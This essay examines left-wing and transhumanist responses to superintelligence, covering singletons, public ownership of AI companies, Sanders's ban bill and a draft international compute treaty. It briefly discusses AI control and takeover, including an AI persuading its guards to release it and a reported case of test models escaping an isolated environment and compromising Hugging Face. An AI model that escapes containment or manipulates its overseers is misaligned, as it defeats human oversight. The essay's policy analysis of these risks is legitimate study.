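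Marx thought of machines as "dead labour", which living workers had made and had to keep in motion. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues think AI could end this dependence, and call it "the power of autonomous capital". They expect AI first to become basic infrastructure, as railways and electricity did. In time, capital might need people less and less. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes their suggestion that human-level AI could make humanity "outdated hardware". Dyer-Witheford told Justie that early capitalism drove people off the land and into factories, and that AI might reverse this over centuries by pushing them out of production.

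They do not present this as certain, and think the present phase could stall. They also disagree with much of the left. Khreiche explains that they think some critics underrate AI by dwelling on the hidden human work behind it, and others are too confident that socialists could take over the machines and use them to free everyone from work.

The owners in the example have 270 to spend, which weakens the obvious objection that businesses need customers and people without wages cannot buy anything. The owners can buy luxuries, and their companies can buy chips, power stations and robots from one another. An economy like that could keep growing while producing very little for most people.

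A better objection is that the pressure to take risks comes from competition, which also exists outside capitalism, and that profit is only one thing people compete for. The Soviet Union had no private shareholders, but rivalry with other states drove it to build weapons that its people would have been better off without. A socialist government afraid of losing an AI race might take the same risks as a company.

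Thomas describes how such pressure could affect people's bodies. Transhumanists defend "morphological freedom", everyone's right to change their body or leave it alone. Thomas argues that competition would turn this right into a demand to change, which he calls "Transcendent Conformity". If one surgeon took a drug that let her operate safely for twenty hours, hospitals might soon expect other surgeons to take it too. Those surgeons could refuse, but they might have to find another job.

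Bostrom thought a singleton could forbid harmful kinds of competition, so it looks like a remedy if competition is the problem. This is awkward for Marxists who say that nobody controls capital, because their argument supports creating a single authority that could control it. It is also awkward for transhumanists who prefer free markets, since they would have to accept a power able to overrule every market. Whether workers gained would depend on who ran the singleton. A company that defeated all its rivals would also escape competition, and it would have no obvious reason to share.

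Yudkowsky's neutral design helps less here. A company that built a machine to carry out everybody's wishes might lose its investors to a competitor whose machine made money, unless it finished first by a wide margin. Open investment would not remove this pressure either. Bostrom observes that if one of several AGI companies declined to sell a harmful product, another might sell it instead. He says the plan would also work with a single company that the government protected from competitors, but then a profit-making business would have hardly any rivals to restrain it.

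Another reply is that class hardly matters if the machine kills everyone. A superintelligence that nobody could direct would kill its shareholders along with their employees, which is why Yudkowsky told Hibbard there was nothing to fight over. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks owners have invented the danger for their own benefit, but it does not address the case in which the machine works and obeys its owners.

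A shared danger also doesn't give everyone the same reason to accept it. Suppose the machines in the example had a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody. The owners would take that risk in return for nearly seven times their old income, while the workers would face it with their pay cut in half. If a public fund held a third of the capital, the workers would stand to double their income, so they might be tempted to take the risk too. Spreading ownership more widely could therefore make the gains fairer but also increase support for a reckless project.

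Some owners would think the risk too high whatever they stood to gain. But if they stopped, their investors could move their money to a company that would carry on, so these owners would be in the same position as the factory owner who wanted to keep her staff.

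## What the critics would build instead

If competition pushes even reluctant owners to carry on, somebody has to be able to stop them all at once. The left disagrees about who, if anyone, should have that power. Some socialists want a stronger state, others trust the state no more than they trust the companies, and anarchists want nobody to have that much power.

### The dictators who retired

H. G. Wells, who belonged to the socialist Fabian Society for a few years, could imagine trusting a dictatorship. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, the novel that Hughes recalled, the dictators are the technicians who still run the world's air transport after the old states collapse. They take power without anyone's consent and make everyone learn a simplified English. Eventually they educate a generation that no longer needs them, and a bloodless coup retires the rulers with honour and dissolves their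 state.

The government Wells proposed fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Wells rejected Marx's view that the working class would bring about socialism and gave the job to people with technical training. This puts him closer to Yudkowsky than to most socialists. Yudkowsky also hoped that a supreme power would look after humanity until people had grown up, and then step aside.

The airmen who rule as dictators in Wells's novel retire, but only because he wrote the story that way. The Bolsheviks also expected their state to wither away, and it lasted until it collapsed in 1991. Wells's airmen would still be less dangerous than a machine, because they grow old, need mechanics who are willing to service their planes, and have to train their own successors.

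### Licences, monitors and votes for machines

In a 2007 talk, Hughes proposed a programme, starting from computer security, to protect people from dangerous machine minds without putting dictators in charge. Governments and security firms already worked together against viruses, and he wanted them to build detectors and countermeasures for machine minds that escape, evolve by accident or come from malicious people. His example was the Storm Worm, a program that had reportedly taken over up to two million computers. When researchers tried to examine it, the infected machines attacked them. Software like this can be very hard to get rid of even though it is nowhere near human intelligence.

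Hughes admitted that the monitors would probably need powerful AI of their own, and compared the monitors to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield. His worry about controlling such AI seems less eccentric now. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

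He also wanted people to enhance their own minds to keep up with machines. Since enhanced people could be dangerous too, any mind, human or artificial, would need a licence for abilities about as dangerous as a car or a gun. Accountable democratic governments would control anything comparable to a bomb. He suggested that perhaps only governments should own a superintelligence above a certain level, as with nuclear weapons. But nine governments have nuclear weapons, so this rule could easily produce the kind of arms race that Bostrom wanted a singleton to prevent.

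Hughes feared reinventing slavery, so he thought machine minds that could understand and fulfill the duties of a citizen should be able to own property and vote. Elections would need rules about copying, because a program that made a million copies of itself could outvote a large city. He also wanted everyone to receive a social wage, an income drawn from what the machines produce, because he expected people who lost their jobs and got nothing in return to turn on the robots.

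None of this requires a world government. Hughes pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which about forty countries restrict exports of weapons, supercomputers and cryptographic software. But each member decides for itself which exports to allow, which is a weak safeguard if a single escaped machine could do irreversible harm.

### A world too unruly to conquer

Anarchists object to monitoring the AI as well as to the AI itself. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Gillis (2018) praises the book but rejects its central question of how to control a mind more intelligent than its makers. Gillis compares such control to parents breaking a gifted child's will because they fear what she might become.

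The methods would also work on people. A project whose members feared that its AI might talk the guards into releasing it could alter the guards' minds so they couldn't change their opinions. A state that could prevent all dangerous inventions could also prevent all resistance. Gillis thinks such a state could be worse than a conscious machine dictator, which would at least have a purpose of its own.

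Gillis would rather make the world hard to take over. People would share discoveries so that nobody got far ahead, and would severely punish anyone who seemed to be heading for uncontested power. They could deter a superintelligence without outthinking it, by being "so unruly and dangerous in aggregate" that it could not risk fighting them. His argument relies partly on the limits of computation. Some problems are so hard that even a vastly faster computer barely helps, and he thinks predicting billions of complicated human brains is one of them.

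He also doubts that a very intelligent mind could have any goal whatsoever. A mind that repeatedly and radically revises its understanding of the world must work out what its old values mean under each new understanding, so he expects its values to shift and perhaps to include other people's values. This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would stay fixed on paperclips forever, but it doesn't show that its new values would be kind or that the change would happen in time.

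The argument about prediction is weaker than it looks, because a chess program cannot work through every possible game either, yet it beats every human player. Sharing discoveries openly would also make them available to anyone who wanted to start a plague. Independent powers protect one another only when one power's failure does not harm the others, as in the example of the ten states.

Gillis's deterrent relies on nuclear weapons, which belong to states, yet he wants a world without states. He says a would-be ruler would need secrecy, because otherwise "the rest of the world will just nuke you". Free communities could boycott or sabotage a dangerous project instead, but they would still have to find it, agree to stop it and deal with neighbours who refused to help. If communities everywhere reliably did all this by shared custom, they would come close to one kind of singleton Bostrom describes,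 a moral code whose followers watch one another.

Gillis's distrust of central power extends to economic planning. He writes that even a "superintelligent Stalin" could not allocate resources to satisfy everyone perfectly. Economists have argued about this for a century. In 1967 the Polish socialist Oskar Lange suggested that computers could replace the market by solving the equations that balance supply and demand. Friedrich Hayek had already objected that planners would not have the right data, because people reveal much of what they know and want only when they act. Faster machines make the calculation easier but do not supply the missing knowledge. A superintelligent planner might get much of it by watching everyone all the time, but few democratic socialists would accept that.

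### Half of every large AI company

The main socialist proposal of 2026 keeps the market but changes who owns the companies. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator and the best-known democratic socialist in American politics, argued for it in June in a New York Times piece, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He reasoned that AI draws on books, art, code and conversations that millions of people produced, and that its owners took most of this without permission or payment. He concluded that the wealth from AI should benefit humanity.

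Senator Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that it would apply to those with more than $200 million in annual sales. The shares would go into a public fund under a seven-member commission. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public and to press for better ones. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

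The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. Finding the money might be harder, because a fast-growing company may pay no dividend, which could leave the fund with little to hand out unless it sold shares. If it had to sell 5 per cent of its shares every year to cover the payments, its half of the companies would shrink to about 30 per cent after ten years, and the public would lose its power to block decisions.

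*All You Fascists Bound to Lose*, published in the magazine In These Times, cites a poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans favoured taking back wealth from AI companies along the lines Sanders proposed. But Sanders's proposal divided the socialist press, and Jacobin, a leading American socialist magazine, published arguments for and against it.

Dustin Guastella supported Sanders in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the public built AI and should own it. He added that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry when its bubble bursts, they should get the companies in return. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going beyond 50 per cent, and says that executives who predict the ruin of millions of workers can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair.

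Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects public ownership of AI altogether. It argues that investors fund AI to make workers' knowledge cheap, and that AI would keep doing so under public ownership, so socialists should build a movement against it. This argument applies much better to a chatbot that replaces a translator than to a program that finds a new drug, and a public owner could at least choose between them.

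Others worry about who would act for the public. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) notes that Donald Trump has also called for large government stakes in AI companies. It would let the people AI affects most, including workers whose jobs are at risk, make the decisions rather than leave them to elected officials. It also cites the economist Cecilia Rikap, who calls American nationalisation a "nationalist trap" because people worldwide supplied the data. Sanders is open to this criticism, since he says AI's wealth must benefit humanity but would send the cheques only to Americans. Rikap wants international democratic control through new public institutions.

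Two further proposals would spread control more widely. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) recommends purpose trusts, which would hold companies and put stated public purposes ahead of profit. Different trusts could pursue different aims. Tortorici and Scholz (2026), in *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, doubt that public agencies weakened by years of cuts could do what the left asks of them, and look to co-operatives instead. Both ideas suit people who fear a single owner, but a trust or a co-operative would still have to compete with companies that took greater risks, unless somebody could make all of them stop.

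Revolutionary groups thought Sanders's plan was far too gentle. Workers' Voice (2026) complained that it would let billionaires keep half of the wealth, and called for abolishing private property in the industry. Blake (2026), in the World Socialist Web Site article *Bernie Sanders’ AI “sovereign wealth fund”*, called the plan a partnership to bail out the technology giants.

A more practical objection comes from outside the socialist movement. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that a public stake in AI companies would tie the public interest to their profits and share prices. A government whose voters get a yearly cheque from AI companies has a reason to treat those companies leniently.

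### A ban from the same senator

On 23 September 2026, Sanders followed this objection with a bill to ban superintelligence, which he introduced with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written rules for it and can review models. The agency would look for dangerous abilities and supervise their removal, along with the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be dissolved.

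The two bills work against each other. Much of the $7 trillion presumably reflects investors' hopes for far more powerful AI, which the ban would prevent. If the shares lost half their value, so would the annual cheque. A government that passed both laws would own a large stake in companies whose most ambitious product it had outlawed. Sanders can reply that this is a good reason for public ownership, since private shareholders would fight the ban much harder.

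The ban's definition of superintelligence covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Taken literally, the first part might already include some models on sale. The announcement, which Orlando Advocate ran as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence more narrowly, as a system that exceeds human abilities across most domains.

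The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In the same month Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence. Left-wing politicians had taken up an aim that Yudkowsky shared. In *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, a left-wing writer argued for an alliance, saying that people who work on AI safety underrate the organised left as a partner.

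### The plan that Yudkowsky gave up

Yudkowsky had come to make the same demand, though in 2003 he had challenged supporters of regulation, including Hibbard, to name one specific, enforceable rule that would help. In a 2023 essay for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he proposed several rules of his own, under which governments would track every graphics processor sold, make no exceptions for their own armed forces and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He and Nate Soares called for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him saying he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty that shuts AI down.

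His institute has since drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training a new AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading models of that year. Training with more than 10²² operations would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would not be much use for training a banned model.

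In Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario of 2001, a superintelligence would have watched over the Solar System and stopped attackers. Under the draft agreement, governments would monitor data centres to prevent a superintelligence from being built. The agreement needs no theory of what humanity would want. It does need far more people to cooperate, but they could repeal it later if it turned out to be a mistake.

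The proposed halt leaves open who would eventually decide to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues intend it to last, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build one safely. They suggest that world leaders could also require solutions to mass unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the halt. A socialist could support a halt on those terms without believing that AI will kill everyone.

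### Does a ban need a world ruler?

Critics who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence may in effect be asking for a singleton. If one superintelligence anywhere could kill or conquer everyone, a ban that most countries obey is not enough. Some authority must be able to find and shut down a secret project in a country that never agreed to the ban, and to stop the most powerful countries if they change their minds. An authority that can inspect and overrule everyone looks very much like Bostrom's definition of a singleton, a single agency at the highest level.

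The argument is strong, but a singleton in Bostrom's sense would also control matters such as taxes and territory. International inspectors already visit chemical plants and nuclear facilities, and nobody considers them a world government. Whether a ban would create a singleton depends on who could overrule the enforcers, whether states could leave, and how far the enforcers' powers would reach.

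An ordinary treaty is not a singleton, because its members can leave. Any member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so a treaty of this kind might not be enough for superintelligence.

The British government's proposal is weaker still. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign at its November 2027 summit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

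- AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future, which is what Hibbard had wanted. His Labour Party calls itself democratic socialist, but none of the four guardrails concerns who owns the companies, and none includes a ban, an inspectorate or a penalty. A government could refuse to sign the compact, or sign it and then ignore it. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart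 president. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham also acknowledged that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit to act.

The draft from Yudkowsky's institute would create institutions with real power. An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that runs the controls. The head of that body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. A surprise inspection would need the agreement of both, so each could block an inspection of itself. The draft therefore puts two powers with separate armies at the top instead of a single agency, and each would rely on its own spies to find out whether the other was cheating.

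Smaller countries would notice the difference less. If Brazil left the agreement, other members would deny it AI chips. They could also sabotage or bomb a Brazilian project to build superintelligence, because the draft allows such "Protective Actions" against any country, whether or not it is a member. The draft forbids attackers to annex territory or change the government, and the Council would review each attack afterwards. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. By the usual tests of accountability, Brazilians would have authorised the arrangement if their government signed it, but they could not remove the people in charge.

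The enforcers' reach might also grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to produce an AI of a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in three years, work that takes 16 chips today would take less than one, and inspectors would have to check ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues consider such checks morally undesirable and doubt that they would be possible. They would avoid the need for them by banning research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

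That would affect a fairly small group at first, since they estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. But they leave room to restrict other fields later, including brain-inspired AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the same draft as its example and does not specify exactly what research to ban. A critic who wants a limited authority should care a great deal about what is banned, because the authority's power over universities depends on it.

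A nationalised project raises the opposite problem, because it would not begin as a singleton but could become one by winning against its foreign rivals. At first, those rivals could oppose it, and voters, courts and a legislature could overrule it at home. Katzke and Futerman warned that a project with a decisive lead over other countries would also have one over its own public, and state ownership does not change that. Sanders's fund is very different from such a project, because it would own half of each of several competing companies, and his other bill would stop them from building the machine.

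Of all the alternatives, an international project comes closest to a singleton, although it sounds fairer. If every government joined one project, banned all others and then built a superintelligence, member states could overrule the project or leave it only until it succeeded. After that, the machine would have no rival and could control whatever its makers allowed, or more if they lost control of it. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose, so a ban that begins as a limited rule could still lead to a singleton.

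| Arrangement | Who can overrule it | Can a state leave? | How far its powers reach | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treaty | Each member, within its borders | Yes | The activities it names | No |
| Manchester Compact | Each government that signs | Yes | Standards that members choose to apply | No |
| Draft global ban | The United States or China | Yes, but the ban still applies to it | Large groups of chips and some research | No, while the two remain independent |
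| Nationalised project | One country's voters and courts, and its foreign rivals | Other states never joined | One country at first | Only if it wins |
| International project | Its members, until it succeeds | Yes, until it succeeds | Potentially everything | Yes, if it builds the machine |

A critic can support an enforced ban without supporting a singleton, provided that the ban stays narrow and at least two strong powers back it. Such a ban may fail, because nobody could stop the United States and China if both decided to cheat, whereas a singleton could stop anyone. The critics therefore have to accept some risk of extinction to keep power divided, just as defenders of a singleton have to accept some risk of permanent tyranny.

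### Whoever holds the chips

Control over computing power would help a tyrant as well as an inspector. If every large group of chips needed government approval, a government could refuse them to an opposition newspaper or a hostile university and call it a safety measure. The two leading powers could also keep poorer countries dependent on them for AI, which is close to what Rikap fears from American nationalisation.

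Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that the present course is much worse, because whoever builds an obedient superintelligence first might gain unrivalled power, and one to ten people might control it. They propose to limit abuse by defining the authority's powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and making its work transparent.

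The comparison assumes a machine that obeys its owners, which they think nobody yet knows how to build. If they are right, the most likely result of the present course is extinction rather than tyranny. This strengthens the case for a halt, but it also means that a halt would create a new risk of tyranny in order to prevent extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely has less reason to accept that risk.

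The draft would also bring chips together in a limited number of known buildings, partly so that other countries could disable them if the host tried to build a superintelligence. This would make it easier for a president to seize the country's computing power. Foreign inspectors in the buildings could raise the alarm, but only while the president let them stay.
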